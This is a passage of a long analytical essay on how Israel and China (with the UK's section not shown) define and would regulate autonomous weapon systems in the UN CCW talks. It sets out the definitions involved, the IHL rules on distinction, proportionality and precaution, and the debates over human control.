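# How Israel, China and the United Kingdom define acceptable autonomy in weapons

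## Autonomous weapons, human control and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva under a United Nations arms treaty to discuss how much of the decision to attack they may leave to such a weapon and what control a person must keep over it. Almost no government there denies that the existing law of war applies, but governments disagree about whether that law is enough and, more fundamentally, about which weapons they are discussing. Israel, China and the United Kingdom have each answered these questions differently, and understanding their answers requires some knowledge of how an attack is carried out.

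### One attack, and where a person can stand in it

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. It launches a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The munition's sensor picks up a radar signal (detection), and software compares the signal with a stored description of the radars the army wants to hit (identification). If two radars match, the software chooses one (selection), and the munition dives on it and explodes (engagement). Soldiers call this a "detect-to-engage" sequence or kill chain, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). Diplomats call identification, selection and engagement the critical functions, to distinguish them from functions such as navigation.

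The Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy radars by itself in the early 1990s, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

An operator can approve each attack, in which case the munition reports the radar it has found and dives only if the operator says yes. Academic writers call this a human "in the loop", and the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous. Or the operator can supervise (a human "on the loop"), in which case the munition attacks unless someone calls it off, so the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Finally, people can choose the area, the hours and the kinds of radar, launch the munition, and have no further part in what follows. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the United States Congress, says this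 is usually called "human out of the loop".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in service in real time and can intervene, and that armies mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. Guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship are typical examples. Mines are the main exception because nobody supervises them.

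A weapon's hardware does not determine the operator's role. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out an entire mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts that person "in the loop". A different order or software setting would put the same drone in another category. Outsiders often cannot tell which setting an army used. A 2021 UN report described attacks in Libya by Kargu-2 drones that had no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputes.

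### Two definitions and what a treaty would cover

The Pentagon and the ICRC both define autonomous weapons by what the weapon does without a person, not by how sophisticated its software is. In the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, the Pentagon counts as autonomous any weapon which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The next sentence of the definition, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes supervised weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with an off switch can still count as autonomous. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed. The change seems to make little difference, since the Pentagon's glossary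 defines an operator as a person, as Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

The ICRC's wording is nearly the same, but it also describes how the strike is triggered. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets for a person to decide on.

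Even so, the two definitions cover different weapons. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because they explode in response to weight or contact without further human approval. The Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes mines. The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also unclear. Semi-autonomous weapons may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether a person has selected those targets, and the Pentagon has not explained how cohesive a group must be.

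The definition matters because a treaty would prohibit only the weapons that fit it. A treaty using the functional definition would cover missile defences that navies already operate, and their owners would want generous exceptions. If the definition also required that nobody can stop the weapon after launch, it would exclude those defences and every munition with a working abort command. The word "lethal" in the official name of the Geneva talks, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), can also narrow the subject, because a state may argue that it excludes a weapon aimed at radars. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. If the definition is narrow enough, a government can sincerely support a ban without giving up any of its weapons.

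The talks have produced no agreed definition, and the American one may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the Pentagon should treat the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would extend the definition well beyond individual drones.

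Defining the weapon does not settle how much human involvement it needs. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the weapon and the surroundings. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also required that a weapon finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for new instructions. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and geography, which are a form of human control exercised entirely before the attack.

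### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules that apply to every attack. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

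These rules are fairly easy to apply in advance to an air-defence radar, which is a military objective by its nature and will still be one when the munition finds it hours later. A civilian lorry is a military objective only while an army uses it for military purposes, and a soldier who surrenders may no longer be attacked. The ICRC bases its case on this difference. Since no one intervenes after activation, the commander must judge at activation whether every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. The commander can do this only if someone has narrowed the possible targets, places and times. In the ICRC's view, attacks on people, whose status changes fastest, are difficult if not impossible to reconcile with that requirement.

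Part of this argument rests on a disputed reading of "attack". Lawyers disagree on whether an attack starts at launch or when the weapon finds its target, and on whether a weapon that strikes ten times has made one attack or ten. The ICRC holds that each target engaged is a separate attack and that each attack begins at activation. This avoids the absurd result of requiring human judgement only once the weapon has found its target, when by definition no person is involved. The ICRC's reading does not by itself show that the law requires control over the weapon after launch, and governments that see no gap in the law can accept much of that reading.

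Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review. Machine learning makes these weapons reviews harder, because if a weapon's functioning can change after activation, reviewers have not tested exactly what the commander launches. The ICRC holds that a weapon whose output no user can understand, predict or explain is indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful under existing law, and it compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Pentagon policy also requires approval from three senior officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and from three before it is fielded. The policy exempts several classes, including supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against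 incoming missiles.

### The treaty and its expert group

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention is a framework whose prohibitions are in five protocols. These deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. New rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

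Supporters of a ban often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as the model. States prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies used them widely, and the ICRC cites both this ban and the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets as evidence that early prohibitions are among the most effective. The parallel is limited because a blinding laser is a single-purpose device that is easy to describe and do without, whereas autonomy is a way of operating many different weapons, some of them decades old. Mines are perhaps the closer precedent. States first restricted them and agreed to a full ban on anti-personnel mines only in 1997, in a treaty they negotiated outside the CCW.

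The CCW's consensus rule gave states a reason to take the issue elsewhere. A decision passes only if no party objects, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence or a whole report. The experts who were to report on autonomous weapons in 2020 finished in April 2021 without an agreed text, and their chair published a summary instead. Routine administrative matters can stall too. The UN's *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of the parties records that in September three regional groups could not name a candidate to chair it; one of them found a chair in October, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and hold no general debate. The argument for the rule is that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the talks, since a treaty without them would mainly bind states that have little to give up.

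After three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and non-governmental organisations attend. It is best known for eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces their history. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to the weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, and states should assess the risks when they design and test them. The most recent principle, added in 2019, is that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use complies with international law.

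None of the eleven guiding principles defines the weapon or specifies how much human control is required. In its report that year, the group also called human judgement "essential" to ensure lawful use. Nobody objected, probably because the wording can be read in two ways. Delegations that want a rule of human control can read it as stating a duty, while those that do not can read it as naming a means of obeying the law, which could be replaced by another that works as well.

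### Two tiers, and two kinds of text

Many proposals for new rules take a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and weapons that target people. For all others, it wants limits on the type of target, duration, scale, area and use near civilians, as well as a supervisor who can step in and switch the weapon off. A milder version prohibits only weapons that cannot comply with IHL, which are unlawful anyway. The expert group came close to this version in 2023, when it concluded that states must not deploy such weapons and should limit the targets, duration and scope of others.

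The rival drafts of 2022, which *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) compares, differed in legal force as well as content. Argentina, the Philippines and six other states submitted a draft Protocol VI, a treaty text with prohibitions, yearly conferences and yearly reports on compliance. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed principles and good practices that each state would carry out in its own system as it saw fit, sharing its experience if it wished. The protocol would bind the states that joined it under international law, whereas a state that departed from the good practices would at most have to explain why.

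In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore argue over the content for three more years without settling the legal form, which was still open after the parties' review conference of November 2026.

Israel holds that existing law is sufficient and contains no separate rule of human control. China would ban only weapons that have all five characteristics it lists. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, holds that Britain needs an official definition of autonomous weapons and proposed one that distinguishes fully from partially autonomous weapons. The British government refuses to adopt such a definition and relies instead on human involvement suited to the context in which a weapon is used.

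## Israel: existing law is enough and human control is not a separate rule

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems that invited governments to send their views to the Secretary-General. Israel replied in 2024 with ten short paragraphs, arguing that the law of war already regulates these weapons adequately and that human control is at most a way of obeying that law, not one of its rules. The claim about human control is much easier to defend than the claim that the law is adequate, and a government could accept either without the other.

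### The argument of 2024

Israel says that IHL fully applies to autonomous weapons, which almost nobody disputes. It also says that IHL "provides a sufficient legal framework for any future use" of them in armed conflict. The second claim does not follow from the first, so Israel needs further reasons for it. IHL applied to lasers before 1995, and states still decided that they wanted a specific ban on blinding lasers.

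One reason is that legality depends on circumstances. Israel calls it "problematic" to judge these weapons by their capabilities alone, without considering where a force intends to use them and how much people contribute to the process. For example, the radar-seeking munition will probably hit lawful targets over a desert where only enemy air defences emit the signal it detects, but with the same software it might destroy a civilian object near an airport whose radar resembles the military one. Israel concludes that delegates should discuss how IHL applies in a given setting and not confuse this with whether a weapon is unlawful in itself.

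This is a good argument against banning autonomy as such. It is weaker against the ICRC's proposals, most of which would limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, the same circumstances that Israel says matter.

Israel then distinguishes the primary rules of IHL, which tell the parties to a war what they must and must not do, from other legal and practical concepts, including control, responsibility, foreseeability, predictability and reliability. Some of these concepts matter in neighbouring fields, such as the law of state responsibility, which settles when a state must answer for a breach, or international criminal law, which does the same for individuals. Some help soldiers apply IHL. Israel objects to treating any of them as rules of IHL, and even to framing prohibitions in terms of them. That last objection would exclude the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons whose effects nobody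 can sufficiently predict.

Israel concludes from this distinction that no requirement in international law refers to "human control" in the use of weapons. It says control "is not an end in and of itself", though control, like other concepts, may help in carrying out various obligations in some circumstances.

Suppose a navy launches a munition against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of ocean and cannot recall it. The munition sinks two enemy warships and harms no civilians. In Israel's view, the navy has broken no rule. If human control were a separate rule, the navy might have broken it at launch, regardless of what the munition hit.

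The United States and Australia have also said that existing law contains no such rule. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, Austria suggested at the March 2025 session that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" came close to an existing rule. The United States answered that neither treaty nor customary law contained one. A United Nations transcript shows that Australia has also told the expert group that the phrase is not an existing norm of IHL. In the draft dated 18 December 2025, the expert group's chair moved the phrase from the part that restates existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This suggests that delegations did not agree that the law already contained it.

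But if the law has no such rule, states may want to write one. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing IHL, and asked for more specific ones, including a ban on systems that target people. Someone can accept Israel's whole account of current law and still agree with Human Rights Watch. Israel therefore has to show that new rules would be harmful or premature, and it argues that they would be both.

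### People decide before launch

Asaf Segev of the Israeli foreign ministry told the expert group on 26 March 2019 that human judgment "will always be an integral part of any process regarding LAWS" (Segev, 2019, *Human Element in the use of lethal force*). He asked delegates to look at the weapon's whole life cycle instead of "a limited slice of the process".

The weapon life cycle Segev described begins with research, development, programming and testing, followed by technical and legal review and then approval. During these phases, he said, people determine how the weapon will operate, and they must make sure that its algorithms suit the circumstances in which forces will use it. For the radar munition, engineers choose the stored description of the enemy radar, testers measure how often the software confuses it with something else, and whoever approves the weapon may attach conditions.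 Planners then choose a mission, and whoever decides to launch is responsible for the lawfulness of the use and should confine the weapon to a certain perimeter or a limited time "if deemed necessary in order to meet the legal requirements".

All of this happens before the munition is launched. Segev mentioned no duty to watch it, keep a data link or be able to call it off, but he did not rule out such duties. An Israeli commander might have to keep an abort command if a particular attack would be unlawful without one. That obligation would come from the rules on distinction or precaution and would apply only where those rules required it.

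The words "if deemed necessary" make Israel's position looser than American policy, which requires such limits for every autonomous weapon. Segev did not say who decides whether they are necessary, though presumably it is the person who launches the weapon. Who decides matters little for warships in mid-ocean but a great deal for lorries on a public road, which may stop being lawful targets within minutes.

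Israel has described its legal review in more detail than any other stage. In *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the diplomat Maya Yaron (2016) explained that a lawyer from the Military Advocate General's Corps examines each new weapon and consults operational, technological and health experts before the army formally approves the project. The lawyer asks whether forces can use the weapon discriminately, whether its design is calculated to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and whether customary law or a treaty that Israel has joined specifically prohibits or restricts weapons of that category. If a weapon is lawful only for some uses, the reviewers require the army to write the restrictions into its operational directives. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not oblige it to hold these reviews, but Yaron called them the best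 instrument a state has for ensuring that it uses only lawful means of warfare.

The lawyer does not have to ask whether anyone can control the weapon after launch. The question about discriminate use is not very demanding either, since a munition that selected targets poorly in a town might still pass if forces could use it lawfully in a desert. The directives would then have to prohibit its use in towns.

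Yaron also said that reviewers consider a weapon's planned uses and the normal circumstances of those uses, and need not analyse unusual applications or misuse. This is sensible for a rifle, because the soldier holding it can respond to unusual situations. With an autonomous weapon, such a situation may arise when no soldier is there. The response then depends on the limits the planner set, and the planner may not have anticipated the situation either.

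Israel restated this idea on 1 September 2026, during the expert group's last session. According to *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United Nations' automatic transcript of that afternoon's meeting, the Israeli delegate said that people can exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, "without implying continuous human supervision". That morning, according to the United Nations transcript, the delegation had argued, in discussing which weapons fall outside the definition, that people planning or carrying out an attack make the critical targeting judgment when they determine the specific target, and that the exact moment of the strike is not essential.

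Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because they have mostly had only Israel's statements to diplomats to examine, whereas the Pentagon's critics can quote its directive and dispute individual words. *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2018 article by Liran Antebi for INSS, a think tank at Tel Aviv University, advised Israel to align itself with the United States and Russia in Geneva. But it also urged the government to consider official, public regulation like the American kind, partly to give its own people clear guidance.

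### Humanitarian uses, the word "lethal" and the choice of forum

Israel opposes new restrictions partly because it thinks these weapons could do good. In 2024 it wrote that they may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity, and that forces can use them to comply with IHL. In *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, a 2019 statement to the treaty's parties, Michal Maayan named better precision, less collateral damage and lower risk to combatants and civilians as possible benefits.

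If this is right, a ban on autonomy could lead to more deaths. If an autonomous munition would destroy a radar with less danger to the neighbourhood than a pilot's bomb, the rule of precaution would give a commander with access to both a reason to choose the munition. However, Israel presents this benefit only as a possibility and does not compare actual weapons to support it. Demonstrating the benefit would require test results on how often a given munition mistakes one object for another in conditions like those of the planned attack. Such results are evidence of reliability, which Israel does not want to become a condition of lawful use. These positions do not contradict each other, but a sceptical delegate can reasonably ask for the evidence before giving the argument much weight.

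Israel also insists that any definition be limited to *lethal* autonomous weapons systems, as the expert group's work has been since it began. In September 2026 it welcomed a proposal to define the weapons by their ability to engage a target "with lethal force". Denmark replied that IHL's rules on means and methods of warfare contain no lethality criterion, and Belgium feared that the words would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant to be less than lethal. Japan supported the addition and read it as still covering weapons whose use kills nobody.

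Denmark's point is awkward for Israel, whose main argument is that existing law governs every weapon equally. If it does, the word "lethal" doesn't change what forces may do today. Israel probably cares about the word because it could affect which weapons a future instrument covers.

Israel has consistently preferred the CCW. In 2024 it praised the convention as a forum devoted to IHL, where military, legal and technical experts can balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. It warned that initiatives elsewhere would duplicate this work and fragment approaches to the issue. It also credited the CCW with the achievements in conventional weapons that have had the greatest practical effect. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW, is another obvious candidate, although it binds only the states that joined.

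The consensus rule also lets Israel block an agreement in the CCW, whereas in another forum it could only decline to join one. Israel defends the rule on the grounds that it promotes inclusivity. Although Israel prefers the CCW, it has not always supported more meetings there. In 2017 it asked for the full two weeks of meetings planned for the following year, but in 2019 Maayan said it would be hard to support a proposal to expand the group's work to 30 days.

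### What changed between 2016 and 2026

Israel's early statements described autonomous weapons as a future technology. Yaron (2017), in *GGE on LAWS*, referred to their "futuristic nature", recommended a careful and incremental approach and hoped that delegates would avoid "apocalyptic scenarios". Two years later, Maayan said the discussion concerned weapons "that do not yet exist". That was true only under a definition narrow enough to exclude Israel's own Harpy. By September 2026, Panama's delegate could tell the expert group that armies were already using the weapons the group had set out to prevent. Israel was by then defending existing IHL as adequate for any weapon with autonomous capabilities.

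Israel's reason for going slowly has changed accordingly. In 2019 it argued that incremental progress was the only responsible course because the weapons did not exist and there were more unknowns than knowns. In 2024 it argued that a "careful and measured" approach was necessary because the technology keeps evolving and people's understanding of it may shift. The newer reason is harder to answer because it will apply for as long as engineers keep improving the weapons. But it would apply equally to other technologies that are still changing, and governments regulate many of those.

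Some of Israel's wording on human judgment has stayed the same. Yaron in 2016 and Maayan in 2019 both said that autonomous weapons "will operate as designed and programmed by humans" and that people would answer for violations. But these early statements described what people would do and left open how much of it was necessary. Maayan listed the appropriate type and level of human judgment, and the right terminology for it, among the questions on which states still differed. Yaron had gone further in 2016, saying that the purpose of testing was that a weapon "should be reliable and its operation should be predictable". In 2024 Israel included reliability and predictability in its list of things that are not rules. The two statements are compatible, since an army can test for predictability without thinking that IHL contains a rule about it, but Israel's emphasis had shifted from the qualities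 a weapon should have to those that nobody may demand.

The phrase "as designed and programmed by humans" has also become harder to interpret. In September 2026 Israel objected to a provision under which only a person could carry out or authorise certain changes to a weapon's mission. Its delegate said that lawful updates may take place within predefined legal and technical limits without a person taking part in real time. A weapon that updates itself within such limits still operates as people designed it, in the sense that they designed the limits, but it may not behave as it did in testing.

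Israel moved towards its critics in one respect. Its 2024 submission said only that human control "may be a relevant concept" in carrying out IHL. On 1 September 2026 Israel proposed a sentence saying that control and human judgment "are needed" to uphold compliance with IHL, provided that people may exercise the control directly or indirectly. It also reiterated that neither is a standalone rule. Three days later the group adopted its report by consensus. A United Nations transcript of 4 September records Turkey's statement that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. Israel's own statements support this reading. The following week Israel welcomed the report as proof that the CCW was the right forum and stressed that it did not prejudge the nature of what had been agreed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High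 Contracting Parties*. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) reports that in November Israel, Russia, the United States and several others considered calls for a new protocol premature and excessive.

### Whether the law requires control without naming it

A body of law may require human control in practice even if no rule mentions it. IHL has no rule that an artillery battery must have an observer, for example, but a commander must do what is feasible to verify a target. If the target is beyond the horizon, the only way to verify it may be to send a person or a drone to look, and the duty to verify then becomes in practice a duty to observe. The sentence Israel proposed in September 2026 can be read the same way. If compliance is compulsory and requires control and human judgment, then control and judgment are compulsory too, at least where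 nothing else can ensure compliance.

The ICRC makes a similar argument. It told the expert group in September 2026 that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. But IHL does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, because existing rules oblige users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. The ICRC expressly denied that this was a new rule. It and Israel therefore broadly agree that human control is not a separate rule, but disagree about what the existing rules require. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

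The duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, and those are people. Software can count the vehicles in a car park, but it cannot owe a duty or be tried in court. Proportionality also requires somebody to judge whether the expected harm is *excessive*. Norway told the group that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and then be able to make the weapon comply with the outcome. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended that the text refer to "human" judgment and "human" control. It also recommended keeping the assurance that only a person can change a weapon's targets and mission, and keeping the ability to deactivate the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), published by a campaign for a treaty, argues that because users may not know what the weapon will hit, people must keep control over how targets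 are specified and over where and how long the weapon operates.

Israel can accept most of this and still deny the conclusion. It can reply that people do make the legal judgments and put them into effect before launch by choosing the targets, area and hours. As Singapore reminded the group, the law holds people to what they could reasonably expect and does not require perfect prediction. Singapore added that control during an attack is sometimes impossible. When missiles arrive within seconds, an air-defence crew has no time to intervene meaningfully. If IHL always required that someone could intervene, it would outlaw defences that few governments regard as illegal. The law therefore requires different things of people in different situations, and Israel can say that such a variable requirement is better described as a means of compliance than as a rule.

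The reply is convincing for missile defence at sea or an attack on a radar in the desert, where the facts that made the attack lawful at launch will very likely still hold at impact. It is much less convincing where the facts change. Norway pointed out that the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so a judgment before activation will not always be enough. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a road for military lorries for six hours, and in the third hour refugees fill the road. Someone watching would call off the attack, but a commander without a data link could not, however careful the judgment at launch was.

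Israel might answer that precautions extend only to what is feasible, and that a gunner cannot recall a shell either. (Israel has not joined the protocol, but it accepts that precautions in attack apply to these weapons.) But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, near where the gunner aimed it, whereas this commander chose both the six-hour window and the lack of a link. By Segev's own standard, the commander should have set a shorter window or a smaller area if the law could not otherwise be satisfied. Applied strictly, that standard brings Israel close to Norway, which asks that people be able to act on a judgment whenever the law requires one, but does not ask for constant or direct control. Pakistan described the remaining gap well when it called care a standard of conduct and capacity an ability to act, since a commander can take great care and still be unable to stop the munition.

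In September 2026, however, Israel went beyond the position that people judge before launch. It objected to wording that might require a person to determine, for each specific use, that the attack would comply with IHL. Its delegate said that IHL does not require human determination, and that the text should concentrate on the legal outcome and leave open how a state reaches it. That approach works fairly well for distinction, since one can check afterwards whether the munition hit a military objective. It doesn't work for proportionality, which depends on the harm and advantage that somebody expected, or should have expected, at the time. An attack that happens to kill no civilians may have been unlawful if the attacker expected it to kill fifty for a trivial gain. An attack may also have been lawful even though it killed several civilians whose presence nobody could have foreseen.

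Perhaps Israel means only that one person's judgment can cover many uses. The officer who sets the parameters of a ship's missile defence has in effect judged every interception it will make that month, and judging each one separately would be pointless. The same arrangement fails for a munition over a town, because whoever set the parameters months earlier could not have anticipated who would be in a particular street on a particular afternoon. The arrangement also makes Yaron's 2016 assurance that Israel would seek individual accountability for violations harder to keep. A prosecutor would look for the person who judged the attack or should have, and if no one had to make that judgment, it is not obvious whom to charge.

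## China: ban only weapons that have five characteristics together

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The other four permanent members of the UN Security Council rejected new law at that session, as did Israel, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). Stop Killer Robots added China to its list of states supporting a ban, which then had 26 names. When the campaigners asked for details, the delegation replied that it supported a ban on use, but not on development or production.

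A few days earlier, China had released a position paper that described these weapons by five characteristics. They are lethal, no person intervenes while they carry out a task, nobody can shut them down, their effects are indiscriminate, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few weapons, if any, have all five, and China has kept to this description ever since.

### From a ban on use to a wider subject

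China's previous paper, from December 2016, supported a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, "to fill the legal gap". China's 2018 paper called only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply. Kania (2018) pointed out within days, in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that it contained no support for such a protocol. The delegation's announcement on 13 April therefore went further than China's 2018 paper.

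Limiting a ban to use has some precedent. The blinding-laser protocol forbids states to use or transfer the weapons, but not to develop or make them. Under a ban on use alone, though, a state could build and stockpile autonomous weapons and have them ready if it decided to break the treaty.

Kania also compared the diplomats' position with what the Chinese military was doing. On the day of the announcement, the air force published details of a competition to test fully autonomous drone swarms. The military's 2011 dictionary of terms defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that distinguishes targets well is not indiscriminate, so it falls outside the description China gave in Geneva.

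In December 2021 China addressed military AI in general. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper to the CCW's sixth review conference and called it China's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI, according to Xinhua (2021), the state news agency. China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority and asked states to comply with humanitarian law and ethical norms, according to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. China returned to autonomous weapons in a paper for the expert group's July 2022 session.

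### The first ten paragraphs of the 2022 paper

In the first four paragraphs of its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China describes these weapons as both a tool of national security and a humanitarian concern, and asks states to balance legitimate defence against that concern. Like Israel, China thinks military AI could reduce casualties and protect civilians.

China considers the definition the key to any practical control (paragraphs 5 to 8). Because the underlying technology also has civilian uses, China expects a wider discussion to produce more disagreement. It wants the group to focus on "weapons systems with autonomous killing capabilities", meaning autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload. China sees no humanitarian concern in the autonomy of a drone that only gathers intelligence, however advanced that autonomy is. A reconnaissance drone that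 identifies targets for another weapon is a harder case, since identification is a critical function.

China also asks the group to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons aimed at equipment and weapons aimed at people. It presumably has these categories in mind when it recommends "tiered and categorized regulation" near the end of the paper. Unlike the ICRC, China does not propose to ban weapons that target people.

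In paragraph 9 China divides the kill chain into observation, orientation, decision and action. It argues that autonomy at some of these stages need not make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences. In paragraph 10 it proposes prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Acheson (2022) reports in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that by July 2022 most states in the group supported some version of this two-tier approach. They disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

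### What makes a weapon unacceptable

In 2018, China used the five characteristics to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general, so a weapon that lacked one of them was arguably outside the subject. In paragraph 11 of its 2022 paper, China uses almost the same list to describe only the unacceptable ones. This is an improvement, because weapons that lack a characteristic now count as autonomous weapons that states might regulate.

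*Lethality* means that the weapon has a sufficient lethal payload and means. This depends on the weapon rather than its target, so a munition with an explosive warhead is lethal even if it attacks only radars. Canada objected in July 2022 that the emphasis on lethality could lead to non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that this was not a problem because the five characteristics belong together. The reply has some merit, because a weapon that kills indiscriminately is lethal anyway, so requiring lethality does not narrow the ban further. But China's definition would still exclude non-lethal weapons from the talks.

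*Autonomy* means an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" of carrying out a task. If the task includes launching the weapon, no weapon qualifies, since somebody always launches it or switches it on. The definition can apply only if the task begins after launch or activation. It then covers any munition that people launch and leave alone, but not a weapon that needs an operator to approve its target.

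*Impossibility for termination* means that nobody can stop the operation once it has started. A weapon with a working abort command falls outside the proposed ban, apparently even if nobody is watching for a reason to abort. China does not say how to classify a munition that its crew can recall only until the final dive.

*Indiscriminate killing* means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This is more extreme than the IHL definition, under which a weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A munition that searched for military lorries but attacked a civilian one every fifth time would arguably lack China's characteristic, because its attacks would still depend on what it detected, but few lawyers would approve its use on a busy road.

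*Evolution* means that the weapon learns on its own from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". If engineers train the software before launch and it does not change afterwards, the weapon does not evolve in this sense, even if it makes surprising mistakes. It is less clear whether a weapon evolves if it only records what it encounters during a mission and acts on that record. China also does not say whose expectations count. A reviewer who tests the weapon before an army buys it is unlikely to know what it will later learn, so its evolution may become apparent only after it is used. China seems to recognise part of this difficulty, since it asks for more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

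### High autonomy under human control

According to paragraph 13, acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" but are always under human control. Forces can use them securely and reliably, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

China thus believes that a weapon can have advanced autonomy and still let a person override it. For example, a radar-hunting munition might carry out its whole attack without help while an operator "on the loop" can still call it off. Kania thought in 2018 that the Chinese military was fairly comfortable with this supervisory role.

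Israel accepts that people may exercise their judgment before launch and then leave the weapon alone. Canada told the July 2022 session that human control over a weapon's life cycle need not mean real-time control in every case. China's standard is stricter. Taken literally, being able to suspend a weapon "at any time" rules out any munition that has lost contact with its operator. Yet in paragraph 7 China names reducing dependence on people and external resources as a main purpose of autonomy. An army has most use for such independence where the enemy jams its radio links, and nobody can suspend the weapon there. Requiring a weapon that loses contact to break off its attack would have reconciled the two paragraphs, but China did not include this requirement.

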